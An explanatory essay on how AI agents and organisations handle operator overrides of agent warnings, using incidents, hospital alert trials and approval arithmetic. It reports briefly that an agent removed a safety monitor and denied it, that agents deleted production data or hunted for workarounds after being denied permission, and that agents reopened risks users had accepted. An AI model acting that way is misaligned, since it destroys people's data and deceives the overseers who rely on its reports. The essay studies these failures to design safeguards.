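In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request may not mean that it can overwrite the history of the shared code. An agent can make the same mistake when an operator overrules it.

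### What the agent should do after an override

Suppose the operator reads the warning about the fax column and answers, "Invoicing moved to a new program last month. Delete it." The operator has seen the agent's evidence and given a reason the agent did not know.

The agent should repeat the warning only if it finds something new. If it finds in the logs that the old invoicing program ran ten minutes ago, the operator's reason may be out of date, and the agent should open its message with that fact. Agents need explicit instructions not to repeat themselves, since in ParanoiaEval they sometimes raised risks again after users had accepted them.

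The agent should also record the warning, the evidence, the operator's answer and the time. This takes none of the operator's attention. If invoices fail that night, the engineer on call can find the likely cause in a minute, and the team can later judge the override by what the operator knew when making it.

Then the agent should do the work as well as if it had agreed. It should not secretly keep a copy of the column it was told to delete. The shop may be deleting the fax numbers to comply with a privacy law, in which case a hidden copy would defeat the purpose. If the agent thinks a backup is wise, it can offer to make one.

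The operator's answer covers only what the warning described. If the agent discovers that the same script also deletes the customers' delivery addresses, it should stop and ask, because nobody has accepted that loss. It should also ask once before an irreversible step if the earlier warning did not make clear that the step was irreversible. A useful question includes the name of the database, the number of records and the age of the latest backup. If the operator has already read all that and agreed, asking again only repeats the warning.

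Refusing is right in far fewer cases. An agent that refused whenever it disagreed would block 98 sound deployments to stop 18 faulty ones. But it should refuse if the operator tells it to erase the audit log first, so that nobody can see who deleted the data. The operator probably has no authority to order that, and the harm falls on people who have not agreed to it. The agent should say openly that it is refusing, explain why and leave the system in working order. It should not pretend to comply or lock the operator out to prevent someone from doing the job by hand.

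### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

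OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to telling GPT to warn once when it disagrees with a decision and then comply. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passages. GPT should raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". It should also flag disagreements with decisions, accept correction and shutdown, and not use delegation or other indirect means to get around a restriction.

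The Spec does provide for confirmation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. Because a change in the facts triggers the question, routine payments don't produce a stream of prompts. OpenAI also tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test, which would suit an agent that has guessed it is in staging. However, users can now override the broader principle that GPT should control and communicate side effects, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

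In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious professional who points out when a plan seems mistaken but respects the decision of the person in charge. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should refuse openly rather than secretly do worse work. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human input is most likely to be worth the delay.

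For the fax column, both companies' guidance would have the agent explain the danger and then accept the operator's decision. Their approaches differ more. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character. The difference would matter most when an agent considers refusing. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says models should follow a chain of command, from OpenAI through developers to users, even when some people might disagree with the result. Anthropic leaves Claude more room to object on ethical grounds. OpenAI's approach makes an agent easier for an operator to predict, while Anthropic's may work better in cases that no rule covers.

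Neither document guarantees the behavior it describes. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Claude also falls short, since Opus 5 tended to reopen accepted risks in ParanoiaEval. Mowshowitz adds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

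### The case for deference and the case for persistence

OpenAI defends deference mainly on grounds of autonomy. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. Most deployment decisions are not moral questions, but a related argument applies to them. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so if it is wrong about some kind of database change and refuses to give way, it will obstruct all of them, while a stubborn engineer would obstruct only one team.

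A careful operator's override is also evidence that the warning is wrong. Suppose the shop's operators override 90% of the 98 false warnings and 30% of the 18 true ones, or about 88 false warnings and 5 true ones. An overridden warning then has about a 5.8% chance of being right, down from 15.5% before the operator answered. The agent should lower its confidence in the warning accordingly.

The best argument for persistence is that operators make some overrides out of habit, without considering the warning. If they click past 90% of true and false warnings alike, the chance that an overridden warning is right remains 15.5%, so the click gives the agent no evidence about whether the warning was right. Customers can also lose their data without having had any say in the override. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem when it writes in the Spec that a model following instructions only literally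 fails to use its abilities in cases people did not fully anticipate.

How far an agent should press a warning depends on whether the operator can undo the damage. Suppose a second question would lead a careful operator to catch half of the real faults among overridden warnings. If the fault would irreversibly delete data worth $50,000, the question is worth about $1,400 on average. If engineers could reverse the fault for $500, the question is worth about $14, not much more than the interruption costs. A single confirmation before an irreversible step is therefore easy to justify, even when the operator is usually right. But if the agent asks after every override, operators will learn to click past the second question too, and they will catch fewer than half of the faults.

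## Organisational rules that reduce mistaken overrides

An agent can ask a second question, but the operator's employer decides what it takes to go ahead after that. The online shop could ask operators for a written reason, require a colleague's agreement, forbid overrides except in an emergency, or make some actions impossible. Each of these rules leaves the operator with less of the decision than the one before:

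| Rule | Who decides | Main cost | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | The operator | A minute per override | Typing "ok" or pasting the last reason |
| Second approver | The operator and a colleague | The colleague's time, and the wait for it | Asking someone who always agrees, or skipping the process |
| Emergency override with a time limit | The operator on call, who explains the decision afterwards | An occasional bad change that nobody else checked first | Calling an ordinary release an emergency |
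| Hard block on irreversible actions | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance | Legitimate work has to wait | Using credentials that the rule does not cover |

### A written reason

A reason for an override is useful only if somebody can check it. An auditor can check "Invoicing moved to a new program last month" against the logs, but cannot check "ok". Organisations might get better answers by asking operators what they know that the agent does not.

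Requiring operators to write a sentence explaining each override probably helps most later, when the team audits its overrides. It might also make some operators reconsider, but hospitals have collected reasons for years, and in one study of outpatient prescribing, auditors still judged 88% of kidney-alert overrides inappropriate.

### A second approver

The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, so 86.4% got past one person. If a second person has the same catch rate and decides independently, the share that gets past both is 0.864 × 0.864, or 74.6%. If the second person follows the first, the share stays at 86.4%.

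| The second approver | Dangerous commands that pass both |
|---|---|
| Always follows the first | 86.4% |
| Follows the first half of the time | 80.5% |
| Decides independently | 74.6% |
| Decides independently and catches half | 43.2% |

At this catch rate, stopping half of the dangerous commands would take five independent approvers, and stopping 90% would take 16. Adding a second approver can slightly increase the share that gets through. If each person checks less carefully because the other will also look, and each catches only 6.8%, 86.9% of the commands get through.

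Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. In the same experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught 6. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, and two engineers on the same team are probably even more likely to miss the same commands.

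The 13.6% figure comes from routine prompts in a test environment, and a colleague who reads one well-explained warning should do better. The organisation can help by hiding the first person's decision until the second has decided, and by giving the second person different evidence, such as the production logs instead of the code.

A second review takes much less time if a team requires it only for overrides. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 deployments takes 250 hours. In the earlier example, operators override about 93 warnings per 1,000 deployments, 5 of them mistakenly. Reviewing only those 93 overrides takes about 23 hours. A colleague who catches half of the mistaken overrides would stop two or three faulty deployments, while one who catches 13.6% would usually stop none or one.

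### Peer review at Amazon

AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a system that customers used. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The second omission matters because Amazon apparently already had a two-person rule. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on a change, but it was working with its operator's permissions. A new rule that applies only to engineers could fail in the same way.

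It is also unclear whether the peer approves a period of access or each command. If the peer approves an engineer's access to production for an afternoon, they make few such decisions and may take each one seriously, but they will not see the command issued three hours later to delete the environment. If they approve every command, they will see the deletion but may have stopped reading by then, and the gain could be as small as in the table above.

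Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, similarly says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that people giving repeated approvals start by doing a good job, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

Amazon's retail business had a more basic problem in March, when some failures were traced to missing safeguards in an internal document described by Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from a Business Insider report. One of these safeguards was a rule that two people must authorize code changes, which was "either lacking or bypassed". NDTV, citing the same report, writes that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. The documents link Amazon's AI tool Q to a different outage, on March 2,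 which lost Amazon about 120,000 orders.

In response, Amazon reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers on these systems must get two reviewers, document each change, and pass automated checks. Dave Treadwell, who runs the retail infrastructure, called this "controlled friction".

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Its denial and the reports of the reset can both be true, since the reported requirements depend on which system a change affects, regardless of who or what wrote it. That is a sensible criterion, because a bad change to the checkout does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it.

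Making approval impossible to skip would probably have mattered more in the March 5 outage than adding a second reviewer. It is unknown whether any reviewer would have noticed the fault.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so it is hard to tell how many reviewers Amazon lost. But Quinn is right that the rule needs reviewers with time to read. If a team requires more approvals without freeing time for them, reviewers will mostly spend less time on each one.

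### An emergency override with a time limit

The best evidence on stronger rules comes from a hospital trial that ended early. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a "nearly hard stop" on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

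The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centers to two groups. In one, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine describes the certification method as deliberately inconvenient. The other group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

With the block, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) without it. At the 13.5% rate, they would have held back in about 26 of the 194 cases, so the block changed roughly 85 orders.

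The university's ethics board initially refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial but stopped it after six months because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, warfarin for two and the antibiotic for the other two. None came to harm, but there was about one known delay for every 21 orders that the block changed.

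The trial measured what clinicians ordered in the first ten minutes, not how many patients bled, so it cannot show whether the block did more good than harm. It does show that even a well-chosen block, with a way to get past it, can delay people who are right to continue. Penn went back to having a pharmacist call about these orders. About 300 of its patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

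Emergency releases have the same problem. Suppose a faulty release has stopped the shop's checkout, which costs $200 a minute. The operator has a repair ready, but the agent warns about it, and the second approver will need 40 minutes to wake up and log in, so waiting costs $8,000. If the warning has the usual precision of 15.5% and a faulty repair would cost $50,000, an approver who catches half of all faults saves about $3,900 on average. The operator should go ahead and have the colleague check the repair afterwards. But if a faulty repair would permanently destroy data worth $500,000, the approver saves about $39,000, and the operator should wait.

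Getting past the block should therefore be quick, unlike at Penn. The shop could let the on-call operator claim extra rights alone, in under a minute, and automatically notify a colleague. The rights should expire after an hour so that the operator no longer has them for the next routine job. For the most dangerous repairs, the shop could require the operator to phone an expert first. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, describes similar hospital blocks that let the user continue after consulting someone such as a pharmacist.

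People will be tempted to call an ordinary release an emergency, especially before a deadline. A short review the next day can discourage this. If the number of emergencies keeps rising, the ordinary process may be too slow. This design follows from the trial and the arithmetic, but no experiment has tested it on software releases.

### Hard blocks on irreversible actions

Few actions should be blocked completely. Good candidates are deleting the production database, its backups or the audit log, because nobody can undo these deletions and they are rarely urgent. Keeping the list short also helps people accept it. HealthITAnalytics, reporting on a review of hospital studies, mentions a study in which staff probably accepted complete blocks, known as hard stops, because they were infrequent.

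Whoever writes a blocking rule does so months ahead, without knowing the circumstances in which it will apply. A company might forbid anyone to delete columns of customer data, then find that a privacy law requires it to delete the fax numbers by Friday. Someone has to be able to change the rule, preferably someone not working to the same deadline.

Blocks on an agent's actions work best outside the agent's own program. AWS describes a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it under stated conditions. A list of permitted actions avoids a weakness of lists of forbidden ones, which can fail to catch a forbidden command if it includes an extra option.

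The gateway can also enforce the order of events. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of blocking a destructive call until the record contains a person's explicit approval. This would make it much harder to skip an approver, but the software can check only that somebody approved the request, not whether they read it.

Companies can also check a rule for false alarms before adopting it. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that AWS has released in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a set of rules implies, then checks for conflicts and for paths to resources that the agent should not reach. A team can see which past calls a proposed rule would have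 blocked before accepting it. For example, if a rule would have blocked 200 calls last month and 198 of them were harmless, the team can narrow the rule before adopting it.

Logic can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that the rules are right. A gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used an access token it found in an unrelated file, and a gateway would not have stopped it from sending the same request directly to the hosting company.

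Brandwine has seen agents look for such workarounds. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it learns only that it lacks permission, it tries another way to do the same thing. Brandwine says Amazon got "dramatically better results" by explaining that the deletion would harm production, but gives no figures. Adding the explanation takes almost no effort, but it works only if the agent heeds it, so Amazon also uses fixed bans on destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions.

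### Protections that do not depend on attention

An operator who has stopped reading can still approve a deletion, but the deletion fails if the agent has no right to carry it out. Other protections let the deletion happen and make it recoverable. Grigorev adopted several of them after an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database:

| Protection | How it limits the damage | Where it falls short | Did Grigorev adopt it? |
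|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | A login for the test account does not work in production | Shared passwords or data reconnect the two | He was considering it for a new project |
| Narrow credentials | The agent's login can read the database but not delete it | Someone has to work out which rights each task needs | He stopped the agent from running Terraform commands instead |
| Deletion protection | The system refuses to delete the database until someone turns the protection off | The same login may be able to turn it off | Yes, in both Terraform and AWS |
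| Independent backups | A copy survives when the database and its snapshots disappear | Newer data is still lost | Yes |
| Tested restores | A regular trial shows that the copy works | A simple test can overlook missing data | Yes, daily |

Before the deletion, Grigorev had relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. Now a program builds a new database from the nightly backup at about 3 a.m., which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It runs one query that counts the rows in a table, then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. He can start this copy if production fails.

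The query shows that the backup opens and that one table is readable, but it would not detect that another table was empty. A nightly backup also misses any changes made after it runs. He deleted the data at about 11 p.m., when the 2 a.m. backup was 21 hours old. A shop that cannot tolerate losing a day of orders has to copy them more often.

Some of these protections depend on each other. Grigorev points out that a command can remove the deletion protection, so an agent with full rights could remove it while pursuing its goal. The protection is much stronger if the agent's login cannot change it, so an agent should have its own login rather than borrow the operator's. According to Brandwine, every agent at Amazon now has its own identity, and the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a particular person.

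The clearest evidence for separation is the reconstructed Replit incident, in which giving the tests their own database prevented the deletions. Support for the other protections comes mainly from how they work and from individual incidents.

Many teams have not adopted even the simplest of these rules. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers restricted what their agents could access, and 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards, although many said they would allow more autonomy if the agents' actions were limited and reversible.

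### How to measure mistaken overrides

Impressions are a poor guide to whether warnings work. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* asked hospital staff how effective their alerts were. Eight of the 17 who answered were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none offered evidence.

A better starting point is the override rate, the share of warnings that operators override. At the online shop, operators overrode 93 of 116 warnings, or 80%. The shop should then find out how many overrides were mistaken. Only 5 of the 93 were, or about 5%, but this figure understates the problem because there were only 18 true warnings, and operators overrode more than a quarter of them. To discover this, auditors also have to examine the warnings that operators heeded.

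If the shop audits only 20 of its 93 overrides, the sample has a 29% chance of containing none of the five mistakes. Auditing all 93 would take about 23 hours at 15 minutes each, which may be worth doing once a year.

The shop also needs to know how often each type of warning is correct. Hospitals have shown that measuring this is practical. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a nine-month pilot of alerts about two blood thinners, in which incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases, or 6.6%. The pilot team also found and quickly fixed two scenarios in which the alerts themselves were faulty. A team running agents could count how many false warnings come from an outdated staging environment and repair it first.

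These measures all require records, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

Planted tests can show how operators respond to warnings known to be true. The shop could submit a change with a known fault, let the agent warn about it, and have the deployment system stop the change whatever the operator decides. If operators heed 14 of 20 such warnings, the best estimate of their response rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The tests also change how operators respond, because twenty of them would more than double the number of true warnings operators see, and an operator might override a real warning because they suspect it is a test. The shop should therefore use few tests and tell its staff they exist.

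### What a target for fewer overrides rewards

Once managers have an override rate, they may want to reduce it. The 116 warnings show why that is a bad target:

| Operators who | Overrides | Faulty deployments let through | Sound deployments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every warning correctly | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge as in the example | 93 | 5 | 10 |
| Click past every warning | 116 | 18 | 0 |
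| Obey every warning | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The operators in the example override less often than the perfect judges but do worse on both kinds of error. Operators who obey everything meet any target, but they waste $49,000 if each stopped deployment costs $500.

Following an agent's advice is more dangerous when the agent recommends an action, as in Amazon's outdated-wiki incident, than when it recommends a delay. A team that tracks mistaken overrides should also track incidents in which someone followed an agent's bad advice. Planted tests can also include bad advice, such as a confident recommendation to restart the wrong server, with a control that prevents any harm.

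### Rotation, approval audits and noisy warnings

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approve more agent code and comment less as they gain experience. They propose three remedies but tested none of them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work, have someone inspect long runs of approvals, and show reviewers the changes in their approval rate together with the defects that followed.

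Rotating reviewers has some indirect support, since people's attention to warnings partly recovered overnight in the brain-scanning experiment. But it may only postpone the problem. If four reviewers share the work, each takes four times as long to gain the same experience, but eventually does. Rotation can also assign a change in the invoicing program to someone who has never seen the program and cannot recognize what is wrong with the change.

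Whether a long run of approvals is suspicious depends on how often a careful reviewer would approve. The most experienced reviewers in the study approved 42.4% of the time. At that rate, a given series of ten reviews has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being all approvals, so such a run is worth checking. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and at that rate a given series of 50 prompts has a 22% chance of being all approvals. An audit of runs that short would mostly find people correctly approving harmless commands. Reviewers could also learn to break up a run by occasionally rejecting a trivial change, so auditors should inspect some approvals at random too.

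Each type of warning should also have a named owner who can repair, narrow or retire it. Without an owner, people ignore a noisy warning but don't feel entitled to delete it. The owner should consider how much loss a warning could prevent as well as how often it is right. Suppose 2% of warnings are right and checking one costs $50. A warning about a misplaced button, which would cost $200, is worth at most $4, far less than the check. A warning about a deleted table, which would cost $50,000, is worth up to $1,000, so the owner should keep it and improve it.

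Narrowing a warning is often safer than removing it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes how the hospital group Sanford Health reduced alert fatigue by turning off certain painkiller alerts in surgical areas, where these drugs are ordered only for short periods. At the online shop, an owner could turn off warnings about deleted tables for temporary databases but keep them for production.

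### Incident reviews that people are willing to contribute to

Audits of overrides depend on operators giving their real reasons. If an organisation punishes operators whose overrides go wrong, they have an incentive to write as little as possible, or to follow every recommendation and blame the agent. Near misses would be the first to go unreported, because nobody else knows about them.

Amazon says it reviews incidents together through a process called Correction of Error, whether or not customers noticed. Quinn considers AWS very good at owning ordinary failures but argues that it behaves differently when AI is involved. Quinn says a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool had contributed and explain what will change, whereas Amazon publicly blamed the engineers. Public statements don't show how an internal review went, and Amazon also announced new safeguards.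 But engineers read these statements too, and blaming "user error" does little to encourage them to report the next mistake.

Brandwine would hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even when that person did not approve each step. This is compatible with a review that does not punish if responsibility means explaining what happened and helping to fix it. According to The Next Web, the purpose is to make people think about how they deploy AI without making them afraid to use it.

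No trial has compared teams that punish mistaken overrides with teams that do not. The shop could get some evidence by counting the near misses operators report each month. A fall in that number might mean deployments have become safer, but if planted tests show no improvement, operators have probably just stopped reporting.
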